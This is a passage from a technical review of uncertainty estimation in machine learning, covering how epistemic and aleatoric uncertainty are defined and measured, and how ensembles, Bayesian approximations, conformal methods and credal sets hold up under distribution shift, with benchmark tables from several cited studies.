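Wizgall and colleagues also checked whether out-of-distribution detection is a fair test of epistemic uncertainty. They trained models on white wines and used red wines, most of which lie far from the white ones, as the unfamiliar inputs. The methods' ranking on this task closely matched their ranking in the main benchmark. But when the comparison used only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the rankings no longer matched. The deep ensemble did best, with an AUROC of 0.67, while the two models that had led the benchmark were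 close to chance, at 0.55 and 0.53. A high AUROC on one set of unfamiliar inputs is therefore poor evidence that a method measures lack of knowledge in general.

### Model error counted as noise

Every method in this benchmark tracked the posterior variance better than the full epistemic uncertainty, which includes the model's own error. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, explain where that error goes. A regression network usually outputs a prediction and an estimate of the noise variance. It learns the second from the squared differences between its predictions and the observed values, so with enough data it learns

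noise variance + (true mean − predicted mean)².

The second term is the squared bias, a systematic error in the prediction, and the network reports it as noise.

A straight line fitted to curved data shows the effect. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and y equals x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-fitting line is flat at a height of 1/3. At x = 0 the true mean is 0, so the line is wrong by 0.33. The learned variance there is the noise variance plus the square of that error, 0.01 + 0.11 = 0.12. This gives a standard deviation of 0.35, more than three times the real noise.

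The epistemic estimate does not reveal the problem. Lines fitted to different samples of 10,000 points would vary at x = 0 with a standard deviation of only about 0.003, because they all have the same error. Adding an x² term would remove this error, but a user would conclude that the data are noisy and that the model has learned all it can.

Neural networks can fit curves, but the regularization that keeps the learned function simple also causes bias. Jiménez and colleagues tested a ten-member deep ensemble on a function that oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. The networks missed the oscillations, and the ensemble estimated high noise and low epistemic uncertainty on the left, when the reverse was true.

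Each method also captures only part of the variation between models. A deep ensemble, for example, leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of training data. Jiménez and colleagues measured both this and the variation between random starts by training networks on 20 separate data sets with ten random starts each, which approximates the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues. Deep ensembles and bootstrap ensembles both underestimated the combined variation.

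They recommend checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Checking for bias is sound advice, but held-out data alone can't always distinguish bias from noise, because either could cause a large average error at a given input. Telling them apart requires repeated measurements or a model flexible enough to fit what the first model missed.

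### A hidden bit that more data never reveals

Bias fits the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty poorly, because a better model removes it but more data may not. Young's example shows that the definition can fail even for a perfect Bayesian reasoner with the right model.

Every training input is at x = 0, where the label is a fair coin toss. The label at x = 1 always equals a hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and has no effect on the labels at x = 0. The task is to predict the label at x = 1.

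The training labels carry no information about the hidden bit, so however many there are, the predicted probability stays at one half and the total uncertainty stays at log 2, or 0.693 nats. Someone who knew the bit could predict the label with certainty, so none of this uncertainty is noise. The mutual information between the bit and the label, the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, is therefore also log 2. Observing a single label at x = 1 reduces it to zero.

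The standard measure classifies all of this uncertainty as epistemic. But the standard definition counts uncertainty as epistemic only if more training data removes it, so this uncertainty must be aleatoric, even though one observation from elsewhere would eliminate it. Young proposes three categories instead of two: noise, uncertainty that more of the same data removes, and uncertainty that only a different kind of data removes. A hospital that has scanned only adults may have the third kind of uncertainty about children, which scanning more adults will not reduce.

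The example also holds if x = 1 appears in the training data but is rare. If one training input in 10,000 is at x = 1, the expected mutual information after n examples is 0.693 × 0.9999ⁿ. It is still 0.63 after 1,000 examples and falls to 0.005 only after about 50,000.

One reply is that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some data. Young accepts that most researchers would say this if asked, but answers that it changes the definition, because whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data one may collect. Young adds that researchers still assume the narrower meaning in practice. They check their estimates by showing that they fall as the training set grows, and some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source.

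Young is right about the definition, but the example does not show that mutual information is a poor guide to active learning. A system that could request a label at either input would find a mutual information of zero at x = 0 and log 2 at x = 1, and would correctly choose x = 1. It would go wrong only if it treated a high value as a reason to collect more data at x = 0.

The boundary also depends on a model's inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the same variability may count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model class and features. If a scan cannot show whether a tumour is malignant, the uncertainty is noise for a model given only scans, but a biopsy could resolve that uncertainty.

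New data can increase epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the hidden bit and the label are two independent coin tosses. Knowing the bit does not help to predict the label, so the mutual information between them is zero. If a sensor then reports whether the two match, knowing the bit determines the label, and the mutual information rises to log 2. Without the bit, the label is still as hard to predict as before, but the uncertainty now counts as lack of knowledge instead of noise.

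### Disagreement that depends on training

Young also describes two cases in which ensemble disagreement doesn't track the mutual information. In one, the networks learn from many simulated versions of a problem, as networks pre-trained on tables of data do. In the hidden-bit problem, the bit is 0 in half of the simulations and 1 in the other half. A prediction of one half gives the lowest log loss, so every well-trained network learns it. The ensemble's disagreement is therefore zero, although the true mutual information remains high.

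An experiment with a slightly noisy version of the problem confirmed this. The correct mutual information was 0.368 nats throughout, but the disagreement in an eight-member ensemble fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. An ensemble that sampled from the true posterior would contain some networks that predict 0 and others that predict 1, but good training removes that difference.

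The other case is a linear model with more weights than training examples. Gradient training never changes the weights in directions that the data do not constrain, so those keep their random starting values. The variance of the ensemble's predictions is then

α² · (length of the part of the input that the data do not constrain)²,

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights. Doubling α quadruples the apparent epistemic uncertainty, although neither the data nor the problem has changed. The estimate is correct only if α happens to match the spread of a sensible prior. With 60 weights and 20 examples, Young's simulated ensembles followed this formula with a median error of 1.9%.

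Deep ensembles in practice lie somewhere between these two cases, so neither result gives the size of their error. But the results fit the finding of Jain and Bates that most of the measured uncertainty comes from random seeds. They also undermine the advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds, because a large starting scale can make the disagreement between ensemble members too high.

### What mutual information measures

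Even an exact posterior may not give a satisfactory measure of ignorance. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) list properties that such a measure should have and check whether the entropy decomposition satisfies them. One property is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner knows nothing.

If a coin's chance of heads is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the decomposition labels 72% of the total uncertainty aleatoric and only 28% epistemic. If the coin instead has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, all the uncertainty is epistemic. The mutual information is then more than three times higher, even though someone who knows that both sides are the same is far from ignorant about the coin. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses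 more than it measures ignorance.

A Bayesian can defend these numbers by pointing out that mutual information measures how much learning the coin's true chance of heads is expected to help in predicting the next toss. For the two-sided coin, knowing that chance would determine the outcome. For the other coin, much of the randomness would remain, because many of the possible chances are close to one half. This is a good reason to use mutual information for choosing what to learn, but a Bayesian who relies on it gives up the claim that mutual information measures how little the model knows.

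Some of the other objections to mutual information are weaker. Spreading a distribution out around the same mean always raises mutual information, because entropy is concave and the spread lowers the expected entropy. Wimmer and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that mutual information can violate the rule that such a spread should increase epistemic uncertainty. They also object that the measure changes when a distribution moves without changing its width. It does, but they overstate the change. For uniform distributions from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.45 to 0.85, they report 0.04 and 0.08 bits, while the formula gives 0.039 and 0.043.

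Their strongest point is that the aleatoric estimate is an average over what the learner currently believes, so it is poor when those beliefs are poor. They trained ensembles and Laplace approximations on between 1% and 100% of two image collections. The noise in the images stayed the same, but in three of the four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as data were added. When they reduced the test images to 3 × 3 pixels, the ensembles' epistemic uncertainty stayed low although accuracy collapsed. They also showed irregular polygons to networks trained on rectangles. The Laplace approximation attributed almost all the extra uncertainty to lack of knowledge, while the ensemble divided it between noise and lack of knowledge.

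Credal sets offer another way to measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that a model that outputs one distribution treats it as precisely known, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero. With a credal set, the highest entropy in the set can serve as total uncertainty, the lowest as aleatoric, and the difference as epistemic. For the coin about which nothing is known, the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1 across the set. The highest entropy is 0.693 and the lowest is zero, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. For the fair coin, both entropies are 0.693, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric.

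This gives the answers that Wimmer and colleagues want in the two extreme cases, but it makes the problem with location worse. An interval from 0.3 to 0.7 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.08 nats, while one of the same width from 0.45 to 0.85 has 0.27. A credal set built from an ensemble's predictions also inherits the ensemble's bias and its dependence on training. Wimmer and colleagues themselves accept that credal sets do not necessarily make the two kinds of uncertainty easier to separate.

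### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many things, including how uncertain a prediction is, how much it would change with more data, how accurate the model is and how varied the data are. They propose starting with a decision and its losses instead of looking for the right pair of measures. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) summarize the proposal in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*. Predictive uncertainty is the expected loss of the best action given the model's beliefs, and epistemic uncertainty is the expected reduction in that loss from new data, given a plan for collecting the data and a method for updating on them.

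In the earlier treatment example, leaving a sick patient untreated had a loss of 10 and treating a healthy one had a loss of 1. At a 0.2 probability of illness, the expected loss from treating was 0.8. A perfect test would reduce that loss to zero, so the reducible uncertainty is 0.8, and the test is worth doing if it costs less than that.

Now suppose the only available test would change the probability to 0.15 or 0.25, with equal chance. The doctor should treat whenever the probability is above 1/11, or about 0.09, so she would treat after either result. The expected loss would be 0.85 or 0.75, which still averages 0.8. The test has no value for this decision, although its mutual information with the illness is above zero.

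The same definition handles the hidden bit without anyone having to decide whether the uncertainty is "really" epistemic. More labels at x = 0 have no value, while even one label at x = 1 is very valuable. However, the user must specify the losses and the data that could be collected, and a general-purpose network may serve many users whose losses differ.

The calculation also depends on the model's own probabilities. If a model treats its bias as noise, as the straight line does, the calculation will show little expected benefit from new data or a better model. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore keep uncertainty separate from performance and insist on checking predictions against outside data. Alamri and colleagues instead include a bias term in their definition of risk. This makes the definition more complete, but measuring the term still requires information from outside the model.

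## How well confidence holds up when the data shift

When the data shift, a network's confidence should fall as much as its accuracy, but it usually falls too little.

### Distorted photographs and scrambled records

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran the distortion test described earlier on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 80 distorted copies of each test set. They also used Criteo, a set of 37 million online advertising records used to predict whether someone will click. They shifted these data by replacing a growing share of the categories in each record with random ones.

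The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on the shifted data. The highest quarter of ECE values came mostly from strong shifts. The deep ensemble had ten members.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Criteo, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
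| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.100 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested | 0.254 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.127 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

Calibration got worse for every method as the images became more distorted. The ensemble's advantage on CIFAR-10 appeared only under strong distortion. On the mildest quarter of the distorted copies, dropout and temperature scaling had an ECE of about 0.02 or less, while the ensemble's lower quartile was 0.031. Results kept improving as the ensemble grew to 50 networks, but five networks gave most of the gain.

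Temperature scaling cut the median ECE on CIFAR-10 by more than half, but the upper quartile was still 0.180. On the advertising data, it made the network's calibration worse.

The dropout results on ImageNet show why ECE should be reported alongside a proper score such as the Brier score. Dropout had a lower median ECE than the single network (0.043 versus 0.102) but a worse median Brier score (0.754 versus 0.733). The ensemble improved on the single network on both measures, with a Brier score of 0.667.

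The ranking of the methods also depended on the data. On handwritten digits, variational inference was the least accurate method before any shift but had by far the best Brier score when the digits were strongly rotated or moved. On the advertising data, it trained so badly that its ECE was 0.254. The ensemble had the best Brier score on that data for most strengths of shift, but dropout scored better once more than about 60% of the categories were random.

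Two further experiments by Ovadia and colleagues used inputs from classes the network had never seen, so they tested detection rather than calibration. In the first, a network learned to sort messages from ten internet newsgroups, and only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on messages from ten other newsgroups. In the second, a network learned to recognize ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, and the test data also included 60 unfamiliar classes. The ensemble again did best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

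### Shifts that arise in use

Digital blur and random categories are easy to produce, but they may not resemble the changes a network encounters after deployment. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses six data sets from WILDS, a collection of shifts taken from practical applications. Four of them test networks on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, satellite images of buildings from other years, images of cells from other experimental batches, and product reviews by new reviewers. The other two involve estimating the wealth of African regions from satellite images and recognizing toxic comments.

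They measured a signed version of ECE, average accuracy minus average confidence, which is negative when a model is overconfident. They tested ordinary networks, deep ensembles, several Bayesian approximations around a single solution, and ensembles of each approximation. One of the approximations was SWAG, the single-network version of Wilson and Izmailov's MultiSWAG.

On the image classification tasks, the ensembles were more accurate and much better calibrated than single models. Building the ensemble from Bayesian approximations instead of ordinary networks improved the results only slightly. Ensembles mainly lowered confidence, however, so they tended to become underconfident where the single models were already well calibrated.

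None of the less computationally demanding approximations was reliable across tasks. The last-layer Laplace approximation was the best-calibrated single model on the wildlife photographs, but it was clearly less accurate than other methods on the satellite images of buildings and on the cell images. SWAG was better calibrated than an ordinary network on the image tasks, but an ensemble of SWAG models was more overconfident than a plain deep ensemble.

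On the two text tasks, contrary to the usual result, ensembles were no more accurate than single models and almost never better calibrated. Every member started from the same pre-trained language model, so Seligmann and colleagues suspect that they all ended in the same mode of the posterior. Variational inference on the last layer gave the highest accuracy on both tasks, but it did not improve calibration, and on the reviews it was clearly more overconfident than ordinary training. Both tasks used the same small language model, DistilBERT, so the ensembles' failure could be specific to it.

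Seligmann and colleagues also tried a seventh WILDS data set, in which a network detects tumours in tissue images from a hospital not in the training data. Much of the drop in performance came from batch normalization, which relies on averages stored during training. When they used averages from the test images instead, the gap between the old and new hospitals disappeared. An apparent failure of uncertainty estimation may therefore be partly an ordinary engineering fault, which is worth ruling out first. The fix requires a batch of images from the new hospital, but no labels.

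Forecasts of numbers can be overconfident in the same way. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) compared the errors of temperature forecasts with the standard deviations the models had predicted. The average gap was 355% of the predicted standard deviation for a single model and 108% for an ensemble of ten. A gap above 100% is possible only when the error is more than twice the predicted standard deviation, so even the ensemble was badly overconfident for some of its forecasts. The models were boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, not neural networks.

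### Engineering predictions beyond the training range

The most detailed evidence on numerical predictions comes from Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They tested 12 methods on seven data sets, each at three levels of shift, and measured how often a 95% prediction interval contained the true value.

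One data set records the output of a power plant at different air temperatures. With no shift, the training and test hours are random samples from the coolest 75% of the record. With a soft shift, both samples span all temperatures, but hot hours are more common in the test data. With a hard shift, the model learns from the coolest 75% and predicts output for the hottest 25%. Four other data sets have a similar hard shift, to older concrete, buildings with more glazing, faster yachts or faster ships. In the last two data sets, the shift comes from a new fault in jet engines and from an air-quality sensor's first winter.

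Every method was tuned only on data from before the shift, as an engineer would have to. The table shows averages over the data sets. The worst group is the part of the test data, such as one range of concrete ages, where coverage was lowest. Width is given as a fraction of the full range of values in the data.

| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, soft shift | Worst group, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
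|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Variational inference | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Boosted trees, bell-curve output | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Random forest, quantile output | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Boosted trees, quantile output | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
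| Neural network, quantile output | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformal quantile | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal quantile | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88, when it answers | 0.36 |

Without a shift, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every data set. Under the soft shift, average coverage fell slightly for most methods, but coverage in the worst group was usually another 5 to 10 percentage points lower. Under the hard shift, the 11 methods that always give a finite interval covered between 40% and 75% of cases. Lawal and colleagues found no consistent ranking among them, although seven data sets are too few to show that the methods are equally good.

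Under the soft shift, only the conformal Gaussian process and the weighted conformal method, which reweights the calibration data, kept worst-group coverage at 90% or above.

Under the hard shift, the Gaussian process kept its lead, but the intervals from its conformal version spanned 67% of the full range of values on average, too wide to give an engineer much to act on. Its coverage was also erratic, at 100% for the older concrete but only 32% for the faster yachts. The result depends on the kernel, the function that sets how quickly the correlation between two predictions fades as their inputs move apart. Switching from the default kernel to the one that did best on validation data lowered this method's coverage on the ships from 100% to 54% and raised it on the buildings from 25% to 72%. The validation data contain no cases beyond the training range, so they can't show which kernel is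 right for such cases.

The weighted conformal method often abstained, returning an infinitely wide interval when too few calibration examples resembled a new case. It did this for 85% of cases under the hard shift, and for 98% in the five data sets where the inputs lay beyond the training range. Abstaining is correct beyond that range, because there are no data on the errors there. The few answers it gave were not always reliable. For the older concrete, it answered about eight cases per run, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

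Lawal and colleagues checked whether poorly estimated weights caused the abstentions. For six data sets they knew the exact weights under the soft shift, and using them raised the abstention rate slightly, from 26% to 28%. The method abstained because the effective number of calibration examples was small. For the yacht data, that number was only 7, and the method abstained on 76% of cases even under the soft shift.

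Tree-based methods failed for a simpler reason. A tree gives the same prediction for every input beyond its last split. For buildings with 40% glazing, two of the tree methods predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m², the value they had learned at 25% glazing, while the true average was 25.4. Their intervals did not shift either, and coverage on this data set was between 2% and 4% for every tree method, with or without conformal calibration.

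The deep ensemble's intervals contained the true value only 60% of the time under the hard shift, but they were usually wider where the errors were larger. The median rank correlation between width and error was 0.65. An engineer could use the widths to decide which predictions to check first, but could not treat them as 95% intervals. Lawal and colleagues suggest that widening all the intervals by a common factor might restore coverage, but they did not test whether a factor chosen before the shift would still work after it.

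Coverage averaged 81% under the engine fault and the winter season, compared with 46% under the other five hard shifts. But these two shifts change the relation between inputs and outcomes, which is hard to detect. For the air-quality sensor, the Gaussian process had coverage between 69% and 74% in every month from December to March, and checks on data from before December gave no warning. Methods based on Gaussian processes had the highest average coverage under hard shifts, but they were the worst on this data set.

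In the jet engine data, a careless split can also break a conformal guarantee even without a shift. Each engine contributes many measurements, so if random measurements are held out for calibration, most come from engines the model has already seen, and its errors on them are smaller than on new engines. Holding out random measurements instead of whole engines lowered coverage on new engines by two to six percentage points.

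These models were small, with at most 3,000 training examples each, and only the air-quality data come from a sensor left in the field over time. The exact figures may not hold for large networks. But even with more training data from the cool hours, an engineer can't learn about the hot hours without assuming something about how output changes with temperature.

### Comparing sets with distributions

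In most comparisons of credal sets with probability distributions, a difference in results may come from the networks rather than the representation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, removed this problem by building both from the same sampled predictions. They gave every prediction equal weight to form the distribution, and kept only the lowest and highest probability of each class to form the credal set.

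The width of a credal set's probability interval and the mutual information can differ on how uncertain a case is. Suppose five networks give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and five give it 0.1. The interval is 0.1 to 0.9, and the mutual information is 0.368 nats. If nine networks give 0.9 and one gives 0.1, the interval stays the same, but the mutual information falls to 0.146 nats. A single outlying network therefore affects the credal set more strongly than it affects the mutual information.

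Wang and colleagues compared credal sets with distributions, using three measures of epistemic uncertainty for each, six kinds of model and 14 benchmarks. Neither representation was better under every measure, and changing the measure could greatly affect the results even within one representation. The differences were clearer in OOD detection than in selective prediction. A claim that one representation beats the other is therefore incomplete without the measure and the task.

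Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared a wider range of methods using a software package of the same name. In selective prediction on ImageNet, an ordinary single network was hard to beat, though some methods based on credal sets and some based on distributions did. The single network did clearly worse at detecting images from very different sources, where deep ensembles and CreRL, a credal method, were among the best. Evidential deep learning and posterior networks did worse than the single network in selective prediction and were among the worst at detecting such images.

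Neither comparison is fully independent, because Wang had helped introduce one method for building credal sets from ensembles, and Timo Löhr, who worked on *probly*, had helped develop CreRL. But neither group reports that its favoured representation performs best in every case, which makes the results more credible.

Hofman and colleagues also used images that several people had labelled, letting the spread of human answers stand in for the true class probabilities. On one set of mouse bone images, four conformal methods met their 90% target on average, but their prediction sets contained at least 90% of the human answers for only 74% to 79% of individual images. On CIFAR-10, credal sets that more often contained the distribution of human answers were also larger.

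*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) likewise proposes checking credal sets directly instead of judging them by tasks such as OOD detection. A direct check would also be useful under shift, but if the reference is human labels, people would have to relabel the distorted images, because blur changes how much labelers disagree.

The evidence on graded shift does not cover belief-function networks. Ovadia, Seligmann, Lawal and their colleagues did not include any, and Wang and colleagues left out random sets because there is no standard way to build them from an arbitrary network's predictions. *probly* measures selective prediction, OOD detection and active learning, but not how calibration changes as a shift grows. In the results described earlier, Manchingal and colleagues measured ECE on ordinary test images. Both they and Sulc tested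 OOD detection with images from other sources. These results don't show whether a belief-function network's confidence would fall along with its accuracy as photographs became more blurred.

### Does higher accuracy explain the gains?

Ensembles are usually more accurate than single networks, and a more accurate model is less overconfident at any given level of confidence. In 2022 Taiga Abe and colleagues argued that the benefits of ensembles under shift come largely from this higher accuracy, and that a single larger network can match an ensemble. If they are right, engineers could train more accurate classifiers instead of looking for better uncertainty estimates.

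Ovadia and colleagues had tried a version of this test by doubling the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer, in their CIFAR-10 networks. Under medium and strong distortion, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals, so size alone doesn't explain the ensemble's advantage. But because accuracy didn't improve, the test can't show how a single network as accurate as the ensemble would behave.

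Seligmann and colleagues report results for distorted CIFAR-10 images. Average confidence is accuracy minus their signed ECE, so the fall in confidence can be compared with the fall in accuracy. The table gives values for ordinary images first, then for the strongest distortion.

| Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.925 → 0.689 | 0.970 → 0.906 | 0.045 → 0.217 | 0.296 → 1.494 |
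| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.927 → 0.629 | 0.920 → 0.770 | 0.008 → 0.141 | 0.216 → 1.312 |
| SWAG | 0.921 → 0.696 | 0.879 → 0.708 | 0.042 → 0.018 | 0.250 → 0.927 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.944 → 0.733 | 0.941 → 0.808 | 0.010 → 0.075 | 0.174 → 0.937 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.940 → 0.728 | 0.841 → 0.646 | 0.099 → 0.082 | 0.258 → 0.841 |

The single network and SWAG have almost the same accuracy in both conditions, but under strong distortion the single network's ECE is 0.217 and SWAG's is 0.018, so accuracy can't explain the difference. Dropout also has a lower ECE than the single network on these distorted images, although it is six percentage points less accurate.

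SWAG succeeded partly because it was underconfident by about four percentage points on ordinary images, so its accuracy could fall some way before it became overconfident. Lowering any network's confidence in advance would give the same benefit, but would worsen calibration on ordinary data. MultiSWAG had this drawback, with a log loss of 0.258 on ordinary images compared with 0.174 for the deep ensemble. But SWAG's confidence also fell more when the images were distorted, by 17 percentage points compared with only 6 for the single network, although both lost more than 22 points of accuracy.

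The deep ensemble's better calibration under strong distortion comes only partly from its higher accuracy. The single network's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.217, and the ensemble's by 0.075. Higher accuracy accounts for 0.044 of that 0.142 improvement, or about 31%, and lower confidence accounts for the rest. This doesn't refute Abe and colleagues, because a larger network trained to the same accuracy might also have lower confidence.

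In the engineering data, coverage tended to fall more where prediction errors grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 77 combinations of method and data set. Small errors are still a poor guide to which method to choose. The three methods with the smallest errors under the hard shift covered only 40% to 55% of cases, and their intervals did not widen as their errors grew.

The evidence that ensembles do better because they are more accurate is strongest for active learning. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Hofman and colleagues, ensembles used to select images for labeling outperformed a single network used the same way. But ensembles trained on randomly chosen images matched the single network's best strategy, so most of the ensembles' advantage came from being better classifiers. On two tabular datasets, most uncertainty methods did not beat a plain network trained on randomly chosen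 examples.

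## Would a more exact posterior help under shift?

Most of the Bayesian methods compared on calibration and coverage under shift use crude approximations of the posterior. Their overconfidence could come from the approximation, in which case better sampling would reduce it. But it could also come from the network's design and the prior over its weights, and then even an exact posterior would be overconfident.

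### Confidence that grows with distance

Part of the problem comes from ordinary training, without Bayesian averaging. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a network's confidence approaches 1 as inputs move away from the data in almost every direction.

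The network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. Each score then changes at a constant rate, so one score eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin unless two classes have identical rates.

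In one dimension, suppose there are two classes and the gap between their scores equals the input's distance d from the training data. The network's confidence is then 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), which is 0.73 at d = 1 and 0.99995 at d = 10. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 only doubles the distance at which confidence reaches 0.99995, to d = 20.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed what changes when the last layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution instead of fixed values. Suppose the single weight in the example has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The gap then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of d, and a standard approximation replaces it with

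z = d / √(1 + πd²/8).

| Distance d | Confidence with a fixed weight | Confidence with an uncertain weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.83 |
| 100 | almost exactly 1 | 0.83 |

Confidence approaches a limit that depends on the variance of the weight. With a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the limit is about 0.9999999, which is no improvement in practice. More training data narrows the posterior, so the limit can rise towards 1 even though the network has learned nothing about distant inputs. A wider prior lowers the limit, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

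Kristiadi and colleagues therefore chose the prior's variance using both ordinary validation images and images of random noise. They then tested a CIFAR-10 network on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 2,000. Its average confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4%, and the AUROC for detecting these images rose from 0.11 to 1.00. On a network for handwritten digits, the same method left confidence on scaled noise at 99.9%. Only making all the layers Bayesian clearly lowered it, to 56% in the best version.

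Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and real photographs therefore can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. On photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian last layer raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.964. The layer corrects a failure that occurs extremely far from the training data, but most shifts in use are of a different kind.

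### Sampling with 512 processors

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, tested whether a much more accurate approximation of the posterior would perform better. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 Google TPU chips. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps and about an hour, and every step used all 40,960 training images. The whole run produced 720 samples and took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. Gillis and Trappenberg still treat the study as the gold standard for what the posterior looks like.

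The table compares this run with methods that need far less computation. The ensemble had 50 networks. The last column gives the share of distorted images on which a method predicted the same class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The first entry in that column compares one chain with the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, distorted images | Agreement, distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
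| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Langevin with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 76.4% | 80.9% |

On ordinary images, the most exact method had the highest accuracy and the lowest log loss. It was also slightly better than the ensemble at detecting house numbers (AUROC 0.881 against 0.853). On distorted images, it did no better than a single network and clearly worse than the other methods. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a single network. Its calibration error on distorted images was sometimes better and sometimes worse than the other methods'.

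This result deserves extra weight because two of the study's four authors, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson, had argued the year before that networks need more Bayesian averaging. The sampler may not have converged. The separate chains agreed closely on about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but some individual weights had clearly not settled. This would give defenders of exact inference a strong objection if the result were only an observation, but a follow-up paper derived the failure from the exact posterior.

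### Weights that the training data never test

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) starts with images of handwritten digits. The corner pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The network multiplies each of these dead pixels by a weight, and the product is zero whatever the weight is, so the likelihood doesn't depend on the weight. Since the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, the posterior for this weight is the same as its prior, however many digits the network is trained on.

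If noise then makes the corner pixels nonzero, every sampled network multiplies their values by random weights. Suppose there are 100 dead pixels, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and noise raises every dead pixel to a value of 1. The pixels then add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1 to the input of each first-layer unit. Standard training avoids this because its penalty on large weights pushes unused weights to zero.

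The random amounts are as often positive as negative, but they don't cancel in a network's average prediction because the ReLUs remove only the negative values. They would cancel in a linear model, where the average prediction equals the prediction of the average weights. In the earlier study, a single network classified about 60% of heavily noisy digits correctly, while a single sample from the posterior classified about 20% correctly. Averaging many samples did not make up the difference.

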